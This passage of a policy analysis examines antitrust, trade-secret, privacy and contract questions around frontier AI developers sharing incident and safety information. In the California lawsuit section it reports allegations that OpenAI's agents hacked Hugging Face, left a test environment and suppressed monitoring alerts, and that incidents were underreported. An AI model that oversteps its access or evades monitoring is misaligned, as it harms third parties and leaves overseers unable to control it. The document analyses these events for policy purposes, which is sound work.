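- fall into the hands of a hostile state, or be developed there, in a way that seriously threatens national security; or
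- be open to break-ins or copying that would create one of the first four dangers or benefit a hostile state.

An account of how OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face would very likely qualify. A file of cases where a chatbot gave bad medical advice probably would not, although some people who want new guidelines would include it.

The range of conduct covered is much wider. An information clause lets companies exchange information or assistance, including staff, software and hardware, if they act in good faith and only to deal with one of these dangers. A separate delay clause covers exchanges to coordinate "delaying or otherwise limiting" the release, use, training or development of AI. Before using it, the companies must tell the Attorney General in writing which danger they want to address and what they propose to restrict. Latta would have them notify the FTC too.

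The delay clause makes the proposal far broader than an exemption for sharing threat reports. It requires notice but not approval. It sets no waiting period or limit on how long a delay may last, and it does not require an outsider to confirm that the danger exists. The notice also stays secret, so a smaller developer might never learn why all the leading companies had stopped offering a certain kind of model.

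The information clause does not permit price-fixing, dividing up markets, boycotts or exchanges of price and cost information. Those limits do not apply to the delay clause. The senators may have left them out there because a plaintiff could describe almost any joint delay as a boycott, but a ban on price-fixing would not have harmed a genuine safety agreement.

The one serious doubt about the wording is whether the delay clause protects the delay itself. The clause protects companies that "provide or exchange information or assistance" to coordinate a delay, and a plaintiff could argue that this covers only the talks. The companies would answer that they must give notice of a "proposed coordinated delay", which would be odd if the delay remained illegal. They would probably win, but Congress could settle the question by adding a few words.

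Companies that receive information under the exemption must use it for safety or security and set up reasonable internal controls against other uses. Only an insubstantial part of an exchange may serve any other purpose. If two developers spend an hour discussing a biological weapons risk and ten minutes discussing when they plan to launch, they may lose protection for the whole conversation.

If someone sues, the companies can defend themselves by showing that they probably acted in good faith and only for the permitted purpose. This affirmative defence is much weaker than a rule that stops people from suing, because a judge may not be able to decide what the purpose was until the plaintiff's lawyers have read the companies' messages and questioned their executives. The defence would at least work in more courts than a review letter, because the Congressional Record text uses the definition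 of antitrust law in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which includes state antitrust law as far as it is consistent with federal law.

The Attorney General can ask a court to stop an exchange. The amendment also gives companies no immunity if the Attorney General decides that they are acting in bad faith or "unreasonably engaging in anticompetitive acts". Only Congress could repeal the exemption, but the Attorney General could do a lot to take it away from a particular group of companies. A developer that had fallen out with the administration would have good reason to worry.

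In March, Felstead had recommended the 2015 Act as a model. It protects companies that exchange signs of cyberattacks and ways to defend against them. Banks and Schiff kept the Act's form and added the power to agree on a delay, which their critics find hardest to accept.

### The path through the defence bill

Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so members often try to attach other measures to it. In July, the Senate ordered the Banks-Schiff amendment "to lie on the table", which means that senators had not voted on it but could take it up later. Gold (2026) reported in September that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the legislation earlier in the year, under the more cautious headline *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*. Neither wording means that the exemption became law.

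The full Senate still seems not to have passed its own bill by mid-October, when Cooper and Burke (2026) compared the House-passed bill with the Senate Armed Services Committee's version in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*. Negotiators from both chambers then worked on a common text, which they expected to release in early December, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. By then, the leaders had approved three measures on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment. Until the negotiators published the text, outsiders could not know whether it included the antitrust exemption.

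Banks has lost a measure at this stage before. In 2025, Nvidia led a lobbying effort, with support from the White House, that removed his plan to give American companies priority access to AI chips.

If the exemption is not in the final bill, its sponsors will have to start again in the Congress that meets in January 2027. Democrats will then control both chambers (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), and the incoming majority has promised many investigations of AI companies. Members who have just campaigned against the power of technology companies may not want to begin by protecting them from antitrust suits, though an exemption would still be possible, and Schiff will be in the majority.

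### Who wants an exemption and who does not

Anthropic has been asking for clarity since at least June 2023, when it told a federal agency that regulators should explain what coordination on safety the antitrust laws allow. In September 2026, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and asked for a waiver. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* describes this as a narrow waiver for coordination on safety measures. But *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reported in October that AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow down together. The two descriptions may be compatible, because an exemption can cover only a few dangers and still let companies take steps as drastic as stopping work on a model.

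OpenAI's Chris Lehane said that talks about safety needed no waiver. This does not contradict Amodei, who mainly wanted a waiver for agreements on pace.

"Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," Ferguson said, according to Mondaq. Some smaller technology companies share his worry that an exemption would protect the leaders, and the secret notices in the Banks-Schiff text would not reassure them. A leading developer can survive six months without a release more easily than a start-up that has raised money to build one product. The leading developer may also have helped decide which products count as dangerous.

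Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC before Ferguson, says existing law can deal with dangerous or defective products and contains no exception for AI. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Antitrust Division under President Biden, argues that the law does not prohibit genuine cooperation on safety, so nobody needs an exemption. Woodward also thinks the present framework is sufficient. Their argument is the stronger one for vulnerability reports and carefully designed tests. But Khan and Kanter were leading the two agencies when the agencies withdrew their 2000 guidelines, which helped create some of the uncertainty companies now complain about.

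Kanter also says that companies do not need to coordinate to make their products safe. That claim is harder to accept for a slowdown, since a developer that slows down alone may lose its customers to one that does not. Ferguson's objection is stronger because it would still apply if the danger were real.

The experts who answered the U.S. Chamber of Commerce in November mostly wanted guidance rather than an exemption. One asked for "prompt (!)" replies to requests for review letters and warned that industries have a long history of using safety to justify anticompetitive standards. Another preferred guidance because the agencies can change it more easily than Congress can change a law that technology has made outdated. A third thought the government should regulate the most advanced models directly, since the main developers had shown they would not put safety first on their own.

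The experts the Chamber quotes are few and unnamed, so the survey is weak evidence of what the profession thinks. Their preference also depends on what they expect companies to do. Guidance that officials can quickly correct works well for managing tests and incident reports, but that flexibility gives a company a reason to refuse when it is about to give up six months of sales.

### Why customers can sue anyway

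The Clayton Act of 1914 lets anyone sue without an agency's permission if an antitrust violation harms their business or property. So the four subscribers could sue over the alleged slowdown deal in September 2026, while federal officials were inviting the companies in to talk.

A review letter or guidelines would not have stopped them. The Justice Department could give the court its opinion, as it did in a music licensing dispute that ICLE mentions. But the judge would decide, and could conclude that the department had misread the law or that the companies had not done what they described.

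The subscribers must first plausibly allege an agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that plaintiffs must allege facts suggesting that rivals agreed to act alike, not just that they did so. Several chief executives praising the same essay on the same day may not meet that test. If the subscribers' complaint does meet it, they can demand internal messages.

The Banks-Schiff exemption would not have covered an agreement that the companies reached in public on 12 September without first notifying the Attorney General. If they had given notice, they would have had a good defence but might still have had to prove it at trial. Congress could also reduce the companies' potential liability, for example by limiting successful plaintiffs to their actual losses, as it already does for joint research ventures that notify the agencies.

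State attorneys general can also sue, and their policies can change with an election. In November 2026, Democrats won the office from Republicans in five states, including Texas and Ohio, so a company that had relied on assurances from the previous officeholders would have to ask their successors for new assurances.

### Meetings at the government's invitation

In September 2026, six technology companies signed the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement on AI safety that includes a line on regular meetings. The meetings may be useful, but an invitation from the White House does not legally protect any agreements the companies make at them.

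In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies that had bought up surplus petrol to keep prices from falling argued that government officials had known and approved. The Supreme Court held that even if officials had "winked at" the scheme, the companies had no immunity, because they had not followed the procedure Congress had set for getting it. AI developers who relied on the Accord would be in a weaker position still, since Congress has set no such procedure for it.

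Companies at these meetings may jointly ask the government to pass a law, including one that would slow all of them down. Since *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), courts have generally protected competitors who lobby together, even when they hope to hurt a rival. This protection does not cover a private understanding that everyone will wait until the law passes.

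An official who attends can still lower the risk in practice by keeping the discussion to an agenda and taking minutes, and federal prosecutors would find it awkward to challenge a discussion that the White House had organised. General encouragement from the government offers less protection. In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, wrote in a memo that the administration would help companies coordinate against distillation. A month later the agencies had still not created a safe harbour, and the Competitive Enterprise Institute cited the memo as a reason for them to do so.

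Meetings convened by the government do bring protection under one existing law, Section 708 of the Defense Production Act. It allows the government to invite companies to draw up a voluntary agreement that helps national defence. The Attorney General has to find that no agreement less harmful to competition would achieve the purpose. Companies that keep to the agreement have a defence against federal and state antitrust suits. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this procedure in 2020 so that competitors could coordinate supplies of medical equipment.

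Officials could try using this section of the law for AI without a new law. It looks like a reasonable fit for sharing information about models that help to build weapons. Using it for a general slowdown would be much more doubtful, because Congress wrote it mainly to help the country obtain what it needs, and a court might not accept that it also lets companies agree to produce less. Unlike the Banks-Schiff text, it provides for a finding by the Attorney General before the companies act.

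### Which exchanges can start without certainty

Developers have already started to share information about threats without an exemption. In April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were exchanging information about distillation through the Frontier Model Forum while still unsure how much they could lawfully share, according to a Bloomberg report that ICLE cites. Developers can therefore share incident data without legal certainty, but certainty would still be valuable, because lawyers who are unsure will cut a report down or hold it back until it is out of date. An updated version of the 2014 statement would help most. A researcher who found a flaw could rely on it that same afternoon, whereas a review letter would arrive long after attackers had found the flaw too.

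Legal certainty is also useful but not essential for joint testing. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's released models in 2025 without it. In 2026 Anthropic went further with Project Glasswing, giving Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and others early access to its Mythos model so they could look for security flaws. The Competitive Enterprise Institute notes that at least one antitrust scholar, Madhavi Singh, warned that the coalition might violate the Sherman Act, but Anthropic had already gone ahead. Two developers who want regular access to each other's unreleased models would still be wise to apply for a review letter, because they would be taking a larger risk and would have time to wait for the answer.

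Mutual verification needs even less legal help when an independent evaluator checks commitments that each company has made independently. Anthropic and OpenAI could both let METR check their commitments without agreeing on anything with each other. But if the evaluator checks that both companies are keeping to a joint slowdown, verification becomes part of the agreement that a plaintiff would attack, and it needs the same legal protection as the rest of the agreement.

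A binding agreement on pace almost requires legal certainty. Developers might sign one without it, and Sam Altman has said that OpenAI would not wait for a waiver. But each developer would risk triple damages and possibly criminal charges, and any member that regretted the deal could leave on its lawyers' advice. Guidelines would not remove that risk, and the department would probably refuse to approve a pause in a review letter. The developers would need either an exemption that clearly covers the delay itself or a law that orders all of them to slow down, which would make an agreement unnecessary.

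## Who owns the information, and who is liable once it is shared

After its antitrust lawyers approve an exchange, a developer still has two worries about the information it sends. A rival could use the information to improve its own products, and somebody could use it as evidence in a lawsuit. Contracts can address most of the first worry. The second is harder to address because two companies cannot sign away the rights of customers, victims or attorneys general.

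### Arrow's paradox

The economist Kenneth Arrow explained why information is hard to sell in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962). Buyers do not know what it is worth to them until they have it, and by then they have no need to pay. Sellers cannot offer a trial, as a car dealer does with a test drive, because they cannot take the information back.

Suppose a developer finds a prompt that gets several companies' models to explain how to grow a dangerous virus. If the developer tells a rival only that such a prompt exists, the rival cannot tell whether its own model is vulnerable or how many engineers to put on the problem. Any description detailed enough to be useful would reveal the prompt, and once the rival has the prompt, it can test it within minutes and start on a fix without owing the developer anything.

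This problem has partial solutions. The finder could run the prompt on the rival's public model and show the rival only the answer. That would prove the flaw is real, though the answer may itself be dangerous. Software companies that reward outsiders for reporting bugs usually pay after seeing the report. They could cheat, but researchers would then take their next discovery elsewhere. Two developers who expect to swap reports for years have a similar reason to treat each other fairly.

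The paradox also matters less for warnings than for defences. A developer that warns a rival can still fix its own model, and it gains if the rival avoids a disaster that would bring new rules for everybody. But a good classifier (a second model that screens requests for dangerous content) may take months to build, and a rival that receives the full design saves those months. Developers are therefore likely to be more willing to share details of attacks than their best defences. The three categories in the Frontier Model Forum's agreement fit this pattern, since they all describe dangers rather than working safeguards.

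Patents are the usual legal answer to Arrow's problem, but an inventor has to publish the invention to get one. Publishing a way around a model's safeguards would be worse than leaving it without an owner.

### Who has a claim to what

| Item | Who has a claim | Main risk in sharing it |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights, the numbers a model learns in training | The developer | The recipient can copy the whole product |
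| Test sets | Whoever wrote the questions, sometimes an outside supplier | A model that trains on the questions makes the test useless |
| Incident logs | The developer, the company its agent attacked, and people whose data appear | Exposure of the victim's weaknesses, and use in court |
| Customers' conversations | The customers, and the developer within the limits of its contracts | Breach of privacy law or contract |
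| A fix based on a rival's report | Usually the company that built it | A dispute over who contributed what |

Rivals can test each other's models through an API, so none of the exchanges considered so far requires sharing weights. Developers give outside assessors more access. OpenAI's four evaluators do not sell competing models, and according to ITPro, OpenAI lets them see source code, training data and checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training) when an evaluation needs them.

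Incident logs are harder, because an incident usually involves more than one company. Hugging Face's investigators recovered about 17,600 actions that OpenAI's agents took between 9 and 13 July, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. They also found two flaws in Hugging Face's own software and established that the agents had reached five customer datasets. If OpenAI had sent its rivals a full account that week, they might have learned how to break into Hugging Face before it repaired the flaws. Before sharing a log, a developer should ask the victim or leave out details of flaws that only the victim can fix.

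The developer that builds a fix normally owns the code. But if the fix relies on a secret that a rival disclosed for some other purpose, the rival may claim that the developer misused it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) explains that the Forum's members avoid some of these disputes by limiting recipients to listed safety uses. Safety uses are still hard to separate from commercial ones, because a change that keeps an agent on task makes it both safer and a better product.

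### How to share a trade secret without losing it

US copyright law requires a human author, so it may not protect model weights. Developers therefore rely heavily on trade secrets. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, the owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret, such as limiting access, marking documents as confidential and making recipients sign confidentiality agreements. The information must also have economic value because other people do not know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means. EU law has much the same conditions.

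An owner who tells a trade secret to someone with no duty to keep it can permanently lose legal protection for it. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), Monsanto, a chemicals company, objected to how a federal agency used and disclosed the pesticide safety data the company had submitted. The Supreme Court held that Monsanto had a protected interest only in data it submitted while the law promised confidentiality. Anyone who receives reports from AI developers should therefore be under a duty of confidence before the first report is shared.

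A confidentiality agreement can also fail to protect information because someone missed a formality. Convolve, which had developed disk-drive technology, signed an agreement that covered oral disclosures only if it confirmed them in writing within twenty days. It failed to confirm some of them, and in *Convolve v. Compaq* (2013) a federal appeals court rejected its claims over those disclosures. A safety researcher who telephones a rival about a flaw could easily forget to confirm the call in writing, so the agreement should cover calls without requiring that step.

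Developers would lose little trade-secret value by sharing most vulnerability reports. A prompt that gets past a safeguard is worth little as a secret once the developer has fixed the flaw, and trade-secret law doesn't protect against someone finding the same prompt independently. Sharing an incident log is riskier if it shows how a company trains or monitors its models.

### What customers have agreed to

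Reports of misuse often start with a customer's conversation, and customers may object even to a developer's own contractors seeing it. In a proposed class action, two ChatGPT users allege that "strangers" at other companies review millions of conversations without consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. A developer would find it even harder to explain sending customers' conversations to a competitor.

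Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a company needs a legal basis to pass on personal data. Protecting security can provide one, but only for the data needed for that purpose. Deleting a customer's name may not make a conversation anonymous, because someone who asks a chatbot about a rare illness and an employer in a small town is easy to identify. In the United States, the Stored Communications Act stops some providers from disclosing the contents of customers' messages without consent or another exception. Courts have not settled how far the Act covers chatbots. Contracts with business customers often keep everything they type confidential, even if it contains no personal data.

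Developers can avoid most of these problems by sharing an attack technique without the conversation it came from. An engineer can rewrite the attack with invented details, check that it still works, and send that version. This fails when other developers need to know who the attacker is, as with a group that opens accounts at several companies. Email and IP addresses can also be personal data, in which case the developer needs a legal basis for sharing them and should send only what rivals need to recognise the group.

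### California's suit against OpenAI

Plaintiffs can use what a company writes about its own failures against it. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, accusing it of unfair competition and of creating a public nuisance. He makes the allegations on "information and belief", a phrase plaintiffs use for facts they do not know first-hand, and no court has tested them.

His evidence comes from several places:

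- OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. It had publicly reported just 27 such incidents, as Rijo (2026) notes in *California sues OpenAI, says it lost control of AI agents*.
- OpenAI disclosed in October that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts. A month later it published research showing that more capable models are harder to supervise. Bonta uses both, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).
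- Bonta also draws on an independent investigation of the Hugging Face attack, as reported in Focal News' *California Sues OpenAI, Alleging 80+ Agent Escapes and Breaches at Government Agencies* (2026).
- He quotes an internal text from 2017, "maybe we should just flip to a for-profit". It seems to come from notes by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, that became public through Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company.

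Few of these are internal safety records. California Attorney General Bonta had served a subpoena on 29 September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He complains that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with only public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. He may get the internal logs in discovery, when each side can demand documents from the other.

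OpenAI's frankness clearly helped Bonta. After the July attack, the company admitted that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers thought important (KPBS, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026). It also called the attack a "warning shot" (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). Bonta can cite that phrase alongside an episode on 20 September, when another agent left its test environment. He alleges that OpenAI noticed within minutes but that the training run continued for two more hours.

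But he also accuses OpenAI of refusing to describe "the full universe of incidents known to the company", according to Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*. OpenAI replies that it has dealt constructively with his office, has published detailed reports, and is being singled out for a problem that every major developer has found.

The gap of more than fifty incidents may harm the company more than any single incident. The two totals may not count the same things, because a loss of control is not always a successful attack. Even so, a company that looked less hard for incidents would have a smaller gap to explain, so its rivals have less reason to look hard.

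A company that says little can also be sued, because victims and journalists can publish what it does not. Days before Bonta sued, four non-profits brought a case against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites news reports of incidents such as an attempt to hack a university's digital library and a false tip to the Philadelphia police.

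None of these cases appears to involve a report to a rival. But such a report would also be an external communication, like those OpenAI gave Bonta in redacted form, and an investigator could demand it from the sender, the rival or a clearing house that passed it on. Other states can demand documents too. The Alabama Attorney General's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) orders OpenAI to produce documents for an investigation into deceptive trade practices.

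### Blame for knowing

A developer that receives a report also takes on a risk. If it learns in March that a prompt defeats its safeguards and does nothing, and somebody uses that prompt to harm someone in June, the victim's lawyers can show that the developer knew. That knowledge makes negligence easier to prove and can expose the company to punitive damages.

Governments already argue this way. The Florida Attorney General accuses OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, of ignoring "internal and external safety warnings". British Columbia has sued the company over a school shooting, alleging that it failed to report the attacker's violent activity on ChatGPT, according to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). Neither case involves a warning from a rival, but a developer would find it hard to dismiss one from a competent rival.

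Staying out of an exchange also carries legal risk, though a cautious lawyer might advise it. In *The T. J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held a tug company liable for barges lost in a storm because its tugs had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court held that an entire industry could be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. If most leading developers receive warnings through a common channel, a developer that refuses them may look as careless as the tug company.

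A developer is better off assigning someone to read reports and keeping a record of what it decides. A developer that judged a flaw minor and wrote down its reasons is in a stronger position than one that never opened the report.

### Privilege, public records and evidence

Attorney-client privilege may not protect a candid report that one developer shares with another. The privilege covers confidential communications with a lawyer to get legal advice, but the Supreme Court held in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981) that it does not cover the underlying facts. A company also normally gives up the privilege by showing the communication to an outsider. Some courts let parties with a common legal interest share privileged papers, but a shared wish for safer models may not count as a legal interest.

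A related rule protects documents that a company prepares because it expects a lawsuit. After a hacker stole customers' data in 2019, Capital One relied on this rule to withhold a consultant's report on the breach, but in 2020 a federal court ordered the bank to give the report to the customers' lawyers. The bank would probably have wanted such a report anyway, and had sent it to about fifty employees, four regulators and an accountant. A report that a developer writes so that rivals can learn from it would be even harder to protect.

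A developer also cannot count on a general privilege for self-criticism. In *Dowling v. American Hawaiian Cruises* (1992), a federal appeals court refused to protect a ship operator's routine safety reviews, partly because companies have good reasons to carry them out anyway. Federal evidence law does generally bar plaintiffs from using repairs a company makes after an accident to prove that it was negligent. This rule makes it safer to fix a flaw, but it often does not cover the report that explains why the fix was necessary.

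Public-records laws matter only when a report reaches a government. A private non-profit such as the Forum does not have to answer requests under the federal Freedom of Information Act, and the Act exempts confidential commercial information that companies give to agencies. California's 2025 frontier AI law exempts critical safety incident reports made to the state from public-records requests. It does not stop courts or investigators from using them, and it gives no special status to reports between developers. The EU's AI Act requires authorities to protect trade secrets and other confidential information, but it does not keep incident reports out of court either. For products sold from 9 December 2026, the EU's new product liability rules let judges order a company to disclose evidence when a claim is plausible.

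The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from lawsuits over sharing signs of cyberattacks, or ways to defend against them, when they share under the Act's terms. Companies that share this information with the federal government do not waive privilege or trade-secret protection. The Act also creates no duty to warn others or act on information a company receives, which largely addresses the worry that a company could be blamed for what it knew.

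The Act would probably cover a report that somebody was trying to steal model weights. A report of a prompt that makes a chatbot explain how to grow a virus fits much less well, because nobody's computer system is under attack. An account of why a company's own agent escaped falls somewhere between the two. The Act also has an expiry date, and Congress has renewed it only for short periods, so companies need to check that it is still in force.

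### Does protection hide wrongdoing?

The case for more protection is that rivals and victims get no help from a report that is never written. The Frontier Model Forum argues that information sharing quickly loses its value if companies fear penalties or lawsuits. It also thinks that taking part in an exchange should not trigger a duty to report to regulators, because such a duty would lead companies to share less. The Forum's members would have to do the reporting, so its position is partly self-interested, but companies do have the incentive it describes. US aviation goes further and offers some immunity to pilots who report their own mistakes.

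The objection is that a company could put damaging facts into a protected report and then refuse to share them with anyone else. The state's list of unnamed victims in the OpenAI case includes government institutions, schools and small businesses, according to Focal News. Carelessly written rules could let every leading developer learn how an agent had broken into a school without the school finding out about it.

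Congress faced the same conflict over dangerous roads. States had to survey road hazards to get federal money, and they feared that accident victims would use the surveys to sue them, so Congress barred their use in court. In 1996 Ignacio Guillen's wife died in an accident at a junction in Pierce County, Washington, for which the county had already requested safety funds, and he asked for the junction's accident records. In *Pierce County v. Guillen* (2003), the Supreme Court upheld the protection but read it narrowly. The county could withhold what it had compiled for the funding programme, but it could not withhold the sheriff's original accident reports just because another office had collected copies.

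That distinction would work for AI. A law could protect the analysis that a developer writes for its rivals and leave its original logs open to courts and investigators. It should not protect a developer that hides an attack from the victim, and whether a developer must report to a regulator should depend on what happened, regardless of what it has told its competitors. Guillen's case also shows the drawback of protecting analysis, since he had a strong interest in knowing how dangerous the county thought the junction was.

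OpenAI's record partly supports both sides. The company published 27 incidents without any special protection, so fear of lawsuits does not stop all sharing. But it seems to have withheld most of its incidents, and nobody outside the company can tell how many of those it would have shared under a narrower rule.

### What to settle before the first exchange

Two developers can send each other a first report before resolving all of this, but they first need an answer to each question below. Most of the answers fit into a contract.

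| Question | What a contract can settle | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Who owns the report and any fix? | The sender keeps its report, each company keeps the fixes it builds, and neither sues the other over them | Bind outsiders who find the same flaw |
| What may the recipient do with it? | Use it for safety work only | Make a researcher forget it |
| How does it stay secret? | Named recipients, with calls covered as well as documents | Override a court order |
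| What about customers? | The sender removes their data or gets permission | Waive customers' rights |
| What if a subpoena arrives? | The recipient tells the sender where the law allows, so that the sender can object | Let either company ignore it |
| What if the recipient does nothing? | The sender has no claim against it | Stop an injured outsider from suing |

The Forum's members have exchanged information under such an agreement since March 2025, without a special AI law to protect their reports. The Forum says the first year of sharing led to concrete safety improvements at member companies, though it does not describe any. Technical findings are the easiest information to share first, because a company can report a working attack on a model without revealing anything about its own conduct.

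A contract can keep a company's frank account of its own failure away from the recipient's sales staff, but only a legislature or a court can keep it from being used as evidence. Until one of them does, developers will probably tell each other the technical cause of an incident but not who ignored the warnings.

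## The agreement between developers and what makes it hold

After two developers settle ownership and liability, they still have to write down what they will exchange. The Frontier Model Forum's members spent about a year with their experts and lawyers on the scope and legal protections of their 2025 agreement, according to *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. Felstead notes that very few details of how the agreement works are public, and his survey of ways to collaborate leaves the structure of a formal agreement to later work. Most of the terms below would appear in any confidentiality contract, but the ban on training is specific to AI.

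| Term | What it settles | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Which incidents, flaws or models the agreement covers | Each company sends whatever costs it least |
| Permitted use | Safety work only, with examples | Product teams use a rival's report to improve what they sell |
| Training ban | No training on reports, test questions or a rival's answers | A tester copies the model it was meant to test |
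| Onward disclosure | Whether evaluators, suppliers or governments may have a copy | The report reaches someone who never promised to protect it |
| Timing | A deadline for sending, and a date before which nobody publishes | The warning arrives after the attackers, or the public learns of a flaw before the fix |
| Who may see it | Named people or roles | Staff who plan releases learn about a rival's next model |
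| Exit | Notice, deletion, and duties that continue afterwards | A company collects its rivals' reports and leaves before it owes any |

Scope is hard to agree on. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that Anthropic's contract with METR, the non-profit evaluator, keeps customer data, legally privileged information and the architecture of its models off limits. But information that a developer regards as crucial intellectual property can also show how risky its model is, and evaluators and developers have argued over such information. OpenAI gives each outside assessor a different scope. Apollo Research gets selected models, training data and records of flagged behaviour, while Transluce looks for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, according to ITPro. Two rival developers could also write a separate scope for each project, which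 would probably be easier than agreeing on a general one.

The training ban needs an exception, because developers often fix a jailbreak by training the model to refuse it. A flat ban would stop the recipient from using the report for its intended purpose. The contract could allow training that makes a model refuse the reported attack and forbid all other training on the report.

Rivals that test each other also have to decide who may publish the results. Anthropic is developing three levels of access for outside evaluators. Only evaluators on the lowest level need its approval to publish. Anthropic can require redactions from those on the two higher levels, but those evaluators can publicly challenge the redactions. A competitor would be an awkward candidate for the higher levels because it could win customers by publishing bad results. Two developers might do better to show each other a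 draft and publish the tested company's reply next to the findings.

A company that plans to leave has good reason to collect reports first. The contract can remove most of that advantage with a notice period, during which the departing company still sends reports but receives none. Holland & Knight also advises companies considering a pacing agreement to deal with liability, export controls and their directors' fiduciary duties. Liability and export controls can matter for testing too.

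### What a court can enforce

Courts routinely handle breaches of confidentiality. If a rival publishes a developer's confidential report on its blog, the developer can show a judge the contract, the report and the blog post. The judge can compare them and order the rival to take the post down.

A promise to share "all safety information that matters" is much harder to enforce. A developer that sues has to prove that its rival knew about an incident, that the incident mattered, and that the rival withheld it, and the evidence is in the rival's files. Usually the developer will not know that it has grounds to sue. If it does sue, it also has to estimate its losses from not being warned, and the rival's lawyers can ask for the developer's own incident files in return.

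A ban on using shared material for training is only partly verifiable. People who write test sets sometimes put a long random string in every file, and a model that can complete the string has very probably trained on the file. But this method can't detect an engineer reading a rival's incident report and using it to design a better training run.

Economists call a contract incomplete when it leaves unsettled what the parties must do in some situations that matter. *Contributions of Oliver Hart and Bengt Holmström to Contract Theory* explains that parties often cannot write a complete contract because there are actions or events they cannot both describe and verify to an outsider such as a court. Tirole (1999) observes that many contracts are vague or silent on key features. When one AI developer has an incident, its rivals often cannot see it, let alone prove it happened.

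Somebody still has to decide whatever the contract leaves open. *Incomplete Contracts and Control* (Hart, 2017) gives the example of a power company that builds a plant next to a coal mine and signs a long-term contract for coal. Ten years later the plant needs low-ash coal, which the contract does not mention. The mine's owner decides what to dig and the plant has no other mine nearby, so he can supply high-ash coal or charge a great deal for low-ash coal. Economists call this hold-up. The power company could have prevented it by buying the mine, or reduced it by building the plant at an equal distance from several mines.

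A developer that holds incident logs has leverage over a rival that depends on them, as a mine owner does over a customer that depends on the mine. The rival can hardly buy the developer, since antitrust authorities would object to a merger of two market leaders. But it can avoid becoming dependent by keeping its own test team, even if the data exchange makes some of the team's work look redundant.

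The parties to a contract can also agree that a certain event will transfer a decision to someone else. Hart describes venture capital contracts in which the investor gains control of a start-up if its earnings or net worth fall below a set level. Developers could agree that if the press or a regulator reveals an incident that a member should have reported, an outside assessor will decide for the next year what that member must share. It is much easier for a court to check whether the incident became public than what the company knew.

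Members could instead promise to pass on, within five days, whatever they report to a regulator about a serious incident. A judge would then only have to look for the regulator's copy. But a company could avoid this duty by telling its regulator less. The Forum's members made sharing voluntary, so a member that sends nothing presumably breaks no promise.

### How the next exchange can replace a court

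Companies keep many promises that no court could enforce, because they want the other side to deal with them again. Two developers that exchange incident reports every month are in this position. A developer that withholds its reports this month gains something immediately but risks losing its rival's reports from next month on.

Let *T* be what a developer gets in a month when it withholds and its rival shares, *R* what it gets when both share, and *P* what it gets when both withhold. The illustrative numbers from the one-round game were 5, 3 and 1. Let *q* be the chance each month that the rival notices the withholding. Once it notices, both stop sharing for good. Let *w* be the weight the developer puts on the next month. If *w* is 0.8, a gain next month is worth 80 percent of the same gain now.

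The calculation takes three steps:

1. By withholding once, the developer gains *T* − *R* now.
2. With probability *q*, it loses *R* − *P* in every later month.
3. One unit in every later month is worth *w* + *w*² + *w*³ and so on today, which adds up to *w*/(1 − *w*).

So sharing is at least as good as withholding if

*T* − *R* ≤ *q*(*R* − *P*) × *w*/(1 − *w*),

which rearranges to

*w* ≥ (*T* − *R*) / ((*T* − *R*) + *q*(*R* − *P*)).

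A developer that withholds every month instead of once faces the same condition, because it makes the same bet each time. The last column of the table shows what happens if only the gain from withholding rises.

| Chance of being noticed each month (*q*) | Minimum weight if *T* = 5 | Minimum weight if *T* = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.78 |
| 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.93 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.97 |

If the rival always notices withholding, even a fairly impatient developer will share. If the rival notices one time in ten, the developer will share only if it cares about next month almost as much as this one. Outside checks that make withholding easier to notice can therefore help enforce the agreement where a court cannot.

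The condition shows when sharing can last, but not how it starts. As in the assurance game, how it starts depends on what each developer expects of the other. A signed agreement can give both developers reason to expect a good first exchange, even if no court would enforce every clause.

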